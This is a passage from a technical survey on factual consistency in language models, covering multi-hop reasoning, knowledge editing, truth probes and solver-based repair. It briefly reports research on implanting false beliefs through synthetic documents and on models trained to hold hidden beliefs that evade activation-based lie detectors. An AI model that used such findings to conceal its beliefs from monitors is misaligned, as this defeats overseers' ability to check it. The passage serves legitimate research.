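| Both single steps right | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| At least one single step wrong | 3 | 37 | 40 |

The gap is 18/60, or 30%. The second row does not count, because a model that cannot name X's mother has no way to work out where she was born. The three correct answers in that row may be lucky guesses, or combined facts that the model learned directly.

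For single-answer relations, most failures of this kind are also contradictions. If a model answers that X's mother is Y, that Y was born in Z, and that X's mother was born somewhere else, the three answers cannot all be true. If it answers "I don't know" to the last question, there is no contradiction, but the failure still adds to the gap. The gap also misses some contradictions, because it excludes every chain in which the model gets any individual step wrong.

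Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in newer models. They gave each model ten worked examples and then a bare query. In one task, the query was a book title and the model had to return the year the book's author was born. Llama 3's gap fell from 72% with 1 billion parameters to 39% with 405 billion, but the instruction-tuned 405-billion version did no better than the 70-billion one. These figures combine four tasks, only two of which chain relational facts. The other two involve arithmetic and translating antonyms.

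Writing out the steps makes the task easier, because once the model has written the bridge entity, only an ordinary one-step question remains. GPT-4o, which answered at once, had a gap of 49%, while the reasoning model o4-mini had a gap of 18%. The difference was smaller for DeepSeek's models, which had gaps of 41% and 31% respectively. Since o4-mini is proprietary, Khandelwal and Pavlick do not claim to know how much of its improvement comes from reasoning.

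They also looked for the bridge entity inside a three-billion-parameter Llama by translating its intermediate layers into words. When the model correctly gave the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared clearly in those layers. When it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, the director did not appear at all. The method can miss information that the model stores in another form, but the result is a reason not to assume that a correct two-step answer came from two separate lookups.

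### Two facts learned separately

Real facts make a poor test of composition because the combined answer may already appear in the training text. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem by inventing 693 chains of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned four models on these facts, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, and the two facts in a chain never shared a document. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-step question and its answer, so that the models could learn what such questions require. The researchers then asked the models the two-step questions for the other 243 chains.

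The models recalled the single facts perfectly and did well on the two-step questions when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance, and the two open models gave the correct city about the same probability as a city taken from another question.

One possible cause is where the model stores the facts. A transformer processes text layer by layer, so it can look up Russ's wife and then her birthplace only if the first fact is stored in an earlier layer than the second. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the chains would be in the right order by chance, so accuracy would be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the first facts into earlier layers and the second facts into later ones, and the models still failed.

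Accuracy on composition rose above zero in easier conditions, when both facts appeared in the same training document or when the prompt stated them. The researchers point out that the shared document may only have let the model learn a direct association between Russ and Showing.

The most informative version joined an invented fact to a real one. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. No training text could have contained the combined answer. The model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it immediately gave the right answer to about 20% of the two-step questions. Assuming each right answer required both facts, the model combined them in roughly three in ten of the cases where it knew both.

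Balesni and colleagues suspect the bridge entity is the obstacle. While learning "Russ is married to Hay", the model learns to produce Hay as an answer, which may leave Hay in a form unsuitable for starting another lookup. They say they cannot explain why a real second fact makes such a difference.

*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* measures how many two-step questions transformers of different sizes can learn. Its results support the hypothesis that a model has to learn each fact twice to answer such questions directly, but only once if it writes out the steps. A plausible reason is that a fact can be the first step in one question and the second step in another, so it has to be available in both early and late layers. A model that learned facts twice would hold two copies of a triple that a knowledge graph stores once, and an update could change only one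 of them.

### Real facts without written reasoning

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* tests models on real facts but leaves out questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training text. The best models could combine the facts in 80% of cases when the bridge entity was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year.

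Newer models do better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested them with questions that combine facts unlikely to occur together, such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in (1900 + (atomic number of Technetium))?" ("No-CoT" means without a chain of thought, or written reasoning.) He chose the questions so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

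| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four steps. The figures for Claude and Gemini come from prompts that had a count from 1 to 300 after the question, which is irrelevant to the answer but gives the model more tokens to process before it replies. Without the count, Gemini 3 Pro got 46% of the two-step questions right. Gemini's results are less certain than the others because its reasoning cannot be switched off. Greenblatt counted every reply that came with reasoning as wrong, but he thinks there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

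These are raw accuracies, so some errors may come from individual facts the model did not know. When Greenblatt put a lookup table for every step in the prompt and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 answered all the two-step and three-step questions correctly. The model therefore seems to have difficulty recalling one fact after another from its weights. Similarly, GPT-3 could reverse a fact in its prompt but not one it had learned in training.

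After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, tried 24 prompts on it and on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning turned off. By his rough estimate, Astra can manage four or five steps and Sol two or three. One set of prompts doubles as a consistency test. To answer each one, the model has to identify a city, recall which inventor gave the city's airport its name, count the letters in that inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. Only the description of the city changes, so the correct answer is always the same:

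| Description of the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Astra has almost certainly learned that Einstein was born in Ulm, yet its accuracy fell from 62% to 20% when it had to recall that fact itself. Each figure comes from 20 or 50 samples of a single question, and Subramani describes the study as unsystematic. He suspects that Astra's advantage comes from its looped design, which gives it several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers.

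### One edit and its consequences

To test whether a model follows links between facts or recalls a combined answer, researchers can edit one fact in the model and ask about another that depends on it. The answer should change if the model derives the second fact from the first, and stay the same if it stored the second fact separately. Questions about existing facts can't settle this without an edit.

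The editing method ROME finds a layer that appears to hold a fact and alters the weights there, and MEMIT does the same for many facts across several layers. MEND trains a second network that converts an ordinary training update into a more local one. Researchers had mostly judged these methods by whether the edited model repeated the new fact in several wordings and kept its answers about other subjects unchanged.

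Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, argued that this is too little. Their test set, RippleEdits, also asks about facts that follow from the edit. One of their examples gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

| Kind of test | Question after the edit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical rule | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
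| Alias | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Composition, edited fact first | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Composition, edited fact second | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Other answers to the same question | Which other siblings does Prince have? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
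| Other facts about the subject | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

The first test uses the symmetry of "sibling of". If the edit changed someone's mother instead, a similar test could check the inverse relation, the new mother's child, or the person's siblings, who should now be her other children. The last two tests matter as much as the others, because a method could produce many of the required changes by disturbing all of the model's knowledge about Prince.

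### The first results on edited models

RippleEdits contains 2,000 facts that had recently entered or changed in Wikidata, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen entities and 1,000 false facts about popular ones. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that the model could repeat, and only test questions that it had answered correctly beforehand. For GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the average accuracies were:

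| Kind of test | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical rule | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Composition, edited fact first | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Composition, edited fact second | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Other facts about the subject | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

Aliases were much easier, with at least 86.8% correct for every model and method. The edit should not have affected the answers in the last row of the table. All of them were right before the edit, but more than 60% were wrong afterwards.

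A model that answers wrongly after an edit does not necessarily retain the old fact. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures of ROME on the seven-billion-parameter Llama. In 20.5% of them, the model gave its original answer, which conflicts with the edit. In 45%, it abstained with words such as "unknown", and in the remaining 34.5%, it named something else or produced unrelated text.

A much simpler method than these leaves the weights unchanged and begins the prompt with a sentence such as "Imagine that Nicholas Carminowe would have been the sibling of Prince". On Llama, it beat ROME by an average of 29 percentage points. GPT-3 scored between 78% and 90% with it, depending on the group of facts.

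*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) focuses on composition, using questions of two to four steps. In one example, edits make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The model must then name the city where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. The main experiments used GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and included only chains whose facts it could recall individually.

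Before the edits, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the combined questions correctly. After editing with MEMIT, it could recall every fact in the chain for 91.3% of the questions but answered only 7.0% of the combined questions correctly. The compositionality gap thus rose from 59.5% to at least 92%. On real changes, such as a new British prime minister, MEMIT implanted every fact, but accuracy on the combined questions fell from 34.3% to 0.3%.

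Part of this fall may come from the loss of a shortcut rather than from damage by the edit. The training text may have mentioned *WALL-E* together with Emeryville, where Pixar has its headquarters, so GPT-J could have known the original answer without following the chain. No text connects *WALL-E* with Beijing, so an edit to an invented fact removes this shortcut, and the accuracy after editing may be closer to the model's real ability to compose facts.

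Writing out the steps helped only a little, although it should make up for the lost shortcut. With written steps, accuracy was 39.5% before editing, 11.8% after editing with MEMIT and 19.9% after editing with ROME. The edited models could usually state the new facts when asked directly, but they often failed to use them when working through a longer question.

Zhong and colleagues then left the weights unchanged and stored the edits in a separate list. Their system, MeLLo, has the model split a question into single steps and answer each one. For each answer, MeLLo finds the most relevant edit, and the model revises the answer if the two conflict. GPT-J answered 38.9% of the combined questions this way, nearly as many as before the edits. The figure fell to 14.2% when the list held the edits for all 3,000 test questions, since the system has to find the right entry at every step.

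### What rational revision would require

These tests assume that every edit has a definite set of consequences. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. Philosophers have long studied how a rational person should revise their beliefs when new information contradicts them. A classical answer is to give up the beliefs that explain the least, but philosophers have no agreed rule for deciding which beliefs those are.

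One difficulty is that a new fact may be consistent with several possible worlds. If someone learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, then both are American, both are Canadian, or both are from a third country, and logic alone cannot determine which. Another is that many consequences are only probable, and how probable depends on what else one believes. Learning that an animal is a vertebrate changes the probability that it is venomous, but few people could say by how much.

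The same doubts apply to some of the expected answers in RippleEdits and MQuAKE. Cohen and colleagues write that a new team for the footballer Lionel Messi might also change his country of residence, which is likely but does not follow logically. Someone who seriously believed that James Watt, who died in 1819, created *WALL-E* would have to revise many beliefs about either Watt or the film, and might no longer be sure where Watt worked. The expected answer, "Beijing", is right only if all other facts stay the same.

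Hase and colleagues propose measuring edits against a calculation with a definite answer. They trained a small language model from scratch on sentences about Wikidata entities, with dependencies between facts built into the data. For example, a person who studied at a school of architecture was more likely to be an architect. They fitted a Bayesian model, which updates probabilities by the rules of probability theory, to the same data and gave it the same edits. The edited language model's probabilities consistently diverged from the Bayesian model's.

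### Facts implanted through documents

The methods tested in 2023 mostly changed one sentence at a time. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. The first was a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 written by another model. The second was AlphaEdit, a newer method that, like ROME, alters selected weights. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if the fact were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

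They then tested consequences more distant from the edit than those in RippleEdits. A model that had learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers dropped ambiguous responses.

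AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a fact without the rest. The system prompt and training on the documents both led the model to use the false fact in these indirect tasks. When the researchers told each model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, the prompted model largely gave up the false fact, while the model trained on documents mostly kept it. The latter also held its position when a second model argued with it over four turns.

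The documents worked less well for facts that contradict basic science. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text. The training had added the new law without removing the old one, so the model held two contradictory beliefs about gravity, each under a different kind of prompt.

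The spread of a false fact to its distant consequences is limited evidence that the model links them. Slocum and colleagues based the training documents on a description several paragraphs long, which included background and possible implications of the false fact. The training text may therefore have stated some of the consequences, and the model could have learned each one separately. However, varied documents spread the fact much better than paraphrases of the description did, so the model did not simply memorise a list of statements.

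### The method or the model

An edit may fail because the editing method is weak, in which case the failure is little evidence of how the model organises its facts. Hase and colleagues list two other possible causes. The model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may have no single set of beliefs and instead imitate the many people who wrote its training text. In the latter case, an edit made through one sentence might change only what the model writes when it imitates one kind of writer.

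Much of the evidence supports the objection. ROME and MEMIT damaged answers unrelated to the edit, which is a fault of the editing methods. GPT-J could follow almost as many changed chains as original ones when MeLLo kept the new facts outside the model's weights. Llama 3.3 70B took up the consequences of a false fact when the fact came from documents, but not when the same fact came from AlphaEdit. The low scores of 2023 therefore cannot show that models store facts in isolation.

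The successes do not show that the facts are linked either, because a fact in a prompt or an external list never enters the weights, and a model that works through a chain in writing can connect facts it has stored separately. A better test would add a fact that has no older version to overwrite, keep its consequences out of the training text and require an immediate answer. The experiment with fictional people and real programming languages meets these conditions. Llama 3 8B answered correctly more often than chance would explain, so it can combine a new fact with some of the facts it had already stored. But it missed most of the questions for which it knew both facts. A faulty edit does not explain these failures, because the model recalled the new facts almost perfectly.

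## Whether internal activations are more consistent than answers

A model that answers "Cardiff" to one wording of a question and "Swansea" to another may still have stored the fact only once. The inconsistency would then arise when the model turns the fact into words. Calderon and colleagues found some support for this hypothesis, since the models they tested had stored many facts that they could not recall directly. But the study relied on the models' outputs, because outsiders cannot read the internal states of commercial models. Researchers can test the hypothesis more directly on open models, whose internal states they can read.

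As a transformer processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for each token (4,096 numbers in Llama 3 8B). These lists, or vectors, are the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the text from the activations, such as whether a sentence is true. An intervention changes or blocks some of the activations to test whether the output depends on them. A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so interventions are better evidence of how a model produces its answers.

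### How a model recalls a fact

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced factual recall in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. It used about 1,200 prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and kept only those the model completed correctly (here with "Apple").

Attention heads in each transformer layer bring in information from earlier tokens. The researchers stopped the last token from attending to other parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining words cut it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked at earlier layers.

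From these and other interventions, Geva and colleagues infer that the model retrieves an attribute in three steps. First, the early MLPs add information about the subject to the vector of its last token, so that this vector encodes many attributes of "Beats Music", for example. Information about the relation then moves to the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector. They observed this extraction in about 70% of predictions.

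This mechanism suggests where some inconsistencies arise. In a left-to-right model, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the subject has the same vector in "Beats Music is owned by" and "Beats Music belongs to". If the model completes these prompts differently, the difference must arise when it processes the relation or extracts the object. In "The owner of Beats Music is", the relation comes first and can affect what information the model gathers about the subject.

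Geva and colleagues did not test this, since they left out wrong answers. They found that the attention heads that extract attributes often store subject-attribute links in their own weights, so the MLPs need not contain the whole fact. Where facts are stored also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early MLPs play a key role in GPT-type models, while attention matters more in Qwen models.

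### One linear map per relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a simple formula could replace the model's calculation from subject to object. If $\mathbf{s}$ is the subject's vector at an intermediate layer and $\mathbf{o}$ is the final vector from which the model reads the object, their formula is

$$\mathbf{o} \approx W_r \mathbf{s} + b_r$$

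The matrix $W_r$ and the vector $b_r$ are the same for every subject of the relation $r$. For "plays the instrument", the same matrix and vector should map Miles Davis to "trumpet" and Cat Stevens to "guitar". The researchers estimated $W_r$ and $b_r$ for each relation from eight examples by measuring how small changes in $\mathbf{s}$ change $\mathbf{o}$. They then scaled up the matrix because the estimates were too small.

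They tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, using only facts the model knew. For 48% of the relations, the formula gave the right object for most subjects. It worked for at most 6% of company CEOs, although GPT-J could name 69 of them. It tended to fail when the objects were people or companies, possibly because a linear code at one layer cannot hold so many names.

Hernandez and colleagues also ran the formula backwards to calculate how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar". Such changes worked best for relations where the formula predicted well (correlation 0.84), so the model seems to use this linear structure. But each relation had only one prompt template, so the experiment does not show whether the same matrix would apply to a second wording.

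The formula can also read a fact from the activations when the model outputs something else. The researchers told GPT-J twice that the capital of England is Oslo and had it complete the sentence a third time. Across 11,891 prompts of this kind, the model ranked the true answer first in 2% of cases. The formula, applied to the subject's vector (here, the vector for "England"), ranked it first in 54%. When the prompt stated the falsehood once and added "Repeat exactly", the model ranked the true answer first in 3% of cases and the formula did so in 63%.

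This is direct evidence that activations can contain the right fact while the output contradicts it. However, the prompts encouraged the model to repeat a falsehood, and it would have answered correctly without them. When a model fails on an ordinary paraphrase, its activations may not contain the right object.

### The same fact in different wordings and formats

Across the paraphrases in ParaRel, Elazar and colleagues compared BERT's last-layer vectors at the blank the model has to fill. The vectors grouped mostly by wording, even for the "capital" relation, on which BERT-large's answers were highly consistent. If the vectors mainly represented the fact, those for the same subject should lie close together in every wording.

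Across relations, the strength of this grouping had almost no correlation with consistency in any model except one variant of BERT-large, where the correlation was 0.395. Elazar and colleagues infer that only part of each vector determines the answer, while the rest encodes features of the sentence that do not affect it. Two activations can therefore be far apart and still lead to the same answer, so overall distance is a poor test of the hypothesis.

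A training experiment in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) separates storage from retrieval more cleanly. A model learned 1,000 facts, and 300 of them appeared in training only as statements. The researchers then tested those 300 in two forms that the model had not seen in training. They varied only how many of the other facts appeared in five further request forms:

| Share of the 1,000 facts in request forms | Correct, list form | Correct, form ending in a colon |
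|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 12.2% | 50.8% |
| 5% | 38.1% | 71.8% |
| 20% | 74.4% | 88.0% |

Replacing the 5% of requests with paraphrased statements had little effect (0.3% and 6.2%). With the requests, the model could retrieve facts whose own training text had not changed, which is strong evidence that it had already stored them and lacked only a way to retrieve them. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) also found that varied restatements and questions make a fact more usable than repetition of one sentence. But that paper's varied text was about the tested fact itself, so it may have improved storage as well as retrieval.

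Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested directly whether a model keeps its facts in a single store and found evidence against it. They asked for 230 facts in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements, at 105 points during the training of OLMo-3-7B. If all formats draw on one store, a fact the model can retrieve in one format should be available in every other format it has learned to handle. In 47.9% of 1,031 testable cases, it was not. The figure for a 32-billion-parameter version was 50.3%.

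These rates depend on the threshold for counting a format as learned, which was reliable retrieval of a quarter of the facts. A model that has only just reached it may still fail on the remaining facts because the format is too hard. A separate statistical test avoids the threshold by checking whether the difficulty of the fact plus the difficulty of the format explains the log probability of the right answer. In the final model, 23% of the variance came instead from particular combinations of fact and format.

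Elhelo and colleagues then searched four other models for the attention heads and MLP neurons that each fact needs in each format. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing the components for a fact in one format reduced accuracy on that fact in that format by 29% to 89%, but changed accuracy by at most 8% for the same fact in other formats or for other facts in the same format. The researchers chose the components using five wordings and tested them on two others, so different wordings within a format seem to share components.

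However, the search penalised any component that affected other formats, so it would have missed a store shared by all formats. The components it found could be separate routes to one store rather than separate copies of the fact. When the model reasoned first, it largely recovered from the removal of components for the format being tested, but removing those for other formats did more harm. Written reasoning may therefore help by letting the model retrieve a fact through another route.

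### Probes that learn from consistency

Other researchers look for a signal that marks statements as true, whatever they are about. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe to find one without telling it which statements were true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The probe assigns them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, and training minimises

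$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term discourages the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. To stop the probe from just detecting "Yes" and "No", the researchers first subtract the average activation of each group of texts.

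On average across five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one option. The probe's accuracy also varied less between prompts, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points against 6.1. When prompts began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

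These results fit the hypothesis that activations are more consistent than answers, but the probe was trained on all the prompts for a dataset, which may have made it steadier. A steady average can also hide changes in individual answers. Many of the datasets concern the sentiment of reviews or the topic of a text, not relational facts.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the training signal does not single out truth. Let $h$ be any feature that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question mentions a banana. If a probe sets $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$, the two probabilities add up to one and the smaller one is always zero, so the probe's loss is zero even though it ignores which answer is correct.

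The proof does not show that a real probe would learn such a feature, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews and trained probes on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Many of the probes learned to tell which word was present, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion. A probe that predicts a character's opinion could be perfectly consistent about someone's birthplace but wrong, if the character was wrong about it.

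*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested the method on plain factual statements and their negations, using a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA. The probes reached a low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time, where 50% is the minimum possible. At the last layer, they gave an average probability of 0.97 to statements without a negation and 0.04 to negated ones, because they had mostly learned to detect the word "not". A false statement would then get a high probability and its true negation a low one, and the two would still add up to about one.

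Levinstein and Herrmann also tested probes trained on labelled statements. These classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts correctly but only 37% to 41% of negated ones, which is worse than guessing. Adding 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53% and 60%.

Further consistency rules would help only up to a point, because truth is not the only property that obeys them. For any statement $x$ and property $P$, such as being commonly believed,

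$$\Pr(x \text{ and } P) + \Pr(\text{not } x \text{ or not } P) = 1$$

A probe that detects "true and commonly believed" can therefore satisfy the rule for negation as well as one that detects truth.

### A shared direction for truth

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, replied that models do have a general signal for truth, which earlier probes had mixed with another signal. They describe the activation for a statement as

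$$\mathbf{a} \approx \boldsymbol{\mu} + \tau\, \mathbf{t}_G + \tau p\, \mathbf{t}_P$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction $\mathbf{t}_G$ always points from false to true, whereas $\mathbf{t}_P$ reverses for negated statements.

A probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot separate the two and learns a mixture. Suppose it learns $\mathbf{t}_G + \mathbf{t}_P$, and the two directions are perpendicular with lengths $g$ and $k$. Along the probe's direction, true and false statements then differ by

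$$2(g^2 + k^2) \text{ for affirmative statements}, \qquad 2(g^2 - k^2) \text{ for negated ones}$$

If $g$ and $k$ are equal, the probe cannot separate true negated statements from false ones. If $k$ is larger, the probe labels true ones false and false ones true, which would explain accuracies below 50%.

Training on both kinds of statement lets researchers isolate $\mathbf{t}_G$. Bürger and colleagues found that it separated true from false statements almost perfectly on topics outside the training data. It also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on German translations, although they had trained it only on simple English sentences. The German result suggests that English and German share a signal for truth, but not necessarily the stored facts behind it. A classifier based on the two directions reached 94% accuracy on factual statements.

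Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities put nearly all negated ones in the wrong order at layers 4 to 10, but handled them well from the middle layers on. At layer 7, $\mathbf{t}_P$ explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and $\mathbf{t}_G$ about 10%. Each explained about 33% at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, and $\mathbf{t}_G$ dominated in later layers. The formula predicts this pattern, which means that the same probe method can show inconsistency at one layer of a model and consistency at another.

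Poulis and colleagues found that the general direction was reliable mainly for recalling facts. It failed when the model had to keep track of intermediate results, for example to count how many of five cities are in Germany. Asking the model to assess whether a statement was correct also changed the direction.

Truth probes are also weak on inverse relations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's 2023 truth probes with a classifier that uses only the words. Probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" scored 97% on statements about Spanish translations, while the classifier scored 49%, so the probes had learned something beyond wording. But probes trained only on "larger than" scored 7% on "smaller than" for a 13-billion-parameter model and 55% for a 70-billion-parameter one. The classifier scored 0%, presumably because it had learned which numbers come first in true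 sentences, a pattern that reverses for "smaller than". A probe can thus transfer to an unrelated topic and still give contradictory results on the inverse of the relation it was trained on.

For simple statements, the general direction is fairly stable across related models. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted it once to Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged in 15 models. In each, it ranked a random true statement above a random false one at least 94% of the time. Judging individual statements reliably is harder. At a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, a probe using this direction typically caught only half of the cases it should have.

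Probes do worse when a model speaks as someone else. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes on 8,916 responses from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and many of the probes failed. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that differ from what they say. Every detector that read activations did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning did well, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs.

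Role-play could affect even answers to simple factual questions, such as where someone was born. Hase and colleagues suggest that a model may imitate the many people who wrote its training text. If so, two wordings of the same question could lead it to imitate different people, and a probe that tracks what the imitated person believes would be as inconsistent as the answers.

### From a truth signal to a single store

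If a probe correctly classified a fact in every wording and language, along with its negation and inverse, the activations would distinguish true from false more consistently than the model's answers do. But the model might still have stored the fact several times, just as it can learn the two directions of a relation as separate associations.

Probing is also an easier test than asking questions, because a statement such as "Dante was born in Florence" already contains the object. The model only has to recognise the object rather than produce it. As with multiple-choice questions, the model could recognise a reversed statement using only the forward association. Researchers also choose the probe's direction, and in contrast-consistent search they choose it for its consistency, so some of the agreement may come from the probe rather than the model.

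An intervention could test whether a model stores a fact once or in several places. Researchers would find the components the model needs for the fact in one wording, change them so that the model gives a different object, and then ask about the fact in other formats, in other languages and in reverse. If the fact is stored once, all the answers should change. Elhelo and colleagues came closest to this test by removing components, which mostly left answers in the other formats intact. But a penalty steered their search away from shared components, and a fair test would have to drop it.

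## Solvers and training methods that make answers consistent

Developers can correct a model's contradictory answers or train the model to contradict itself less often. Correction leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it needs extra software and extra questions every time. Training avoids both, but it can make a model's answers agree without making them true.

### How a solver repairs a set of answers

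A repair starts with a set of yes-or-no answers and a set of rules. Each answer has a weight, which is the model's confidence in it, and each rule has a weight too. A program called a weighted MaxSAT solver (short for "maximum satisfiability") then looks for the truth values that give up the least total weight:

$$\text{cost} = \sum_{\text{changed answers}} \text{confidence} \; + \sum_{\text{broken rules}} \text{weight}$$

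Suppose a model affirms "a swallow is a bird" with confidence 0.9 and "a swallow has gills" with confidence 0.6, and a rule of weight 1 states that birds have no gills. The table gives the cost of each combination, first with these numbers and then with the confidence in gills raised to 0.95:

| Bird | Gills | What the solver gives up | Cost, gills at 0.6 | Cost, gills at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
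| Yes | Yes | The rule | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Yes | No | The answer about gills | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| No | Yes | The answer about birds | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| No | No | Both answers | 1.5 | 1.85 |

If the model's confidence that a swallow has gills is 0.6, the lowest-penalty repair is to reject that claim, which is correct. If the confidence is 0.95, the lowest-penalty repair is to keep the claim and deny that a swallow is a bird. Both results are consistent, but the second replaces a true answer with a false one. The solver works only from the confidences and the rules, so its repairs can be no better than those.

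Many related answers can together outweigh one confident mistake. Suppose the model also affirms, with confidence 0.8, that a swallow has feathers, and a second rule, with weight 1, is that anything with feathers is a bird. Denying that a swallow is a bird now carries a penalty of 1.7, because the solver also has to deny that it has feathers, while denying that it has gills still carries a penalty of 0.95.

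Several weak rules can together lead a solver to reverse a correct answer. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that correctly denied that a rat is a cat and affirmed that rats have tails and catch mice. Several weak rules suggested that an animal with these properties might be a cat. Together they outweighed a strong rule to the contrary, and the solver changed the answer to "a rat is a cat".

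### Where the rules come from

For BeliefBank, people selected and checked the rules. Kassner and colleagues took facts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and turned a fact such as "dogs have tails" into the rule "if X is a dog, X has a tail". They also treated neighbouring categories in ConceptNet and WordNet, such as dogs and birds, as mutually exclusive. This produced 2,612 rules. Weaker rules ran in the other direction, from having a tail to being a dog, a cat or some other animal with a tail, because otherwise the solver could satisfy every implication by marking every statement false.

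BeliefBank keeps the repaired answers and adds relevant ones to later prompts. In one example, the model wrongly answered that a swallow has gills, but answered correctly when the prompt first stated that a swallow is not a fish. The same mechanism can spread errors. When the prompt included an earlier mistaken answer, "A poodle is not a mammal", the model changed its answer on whether a poodle is a dog from yes to no.

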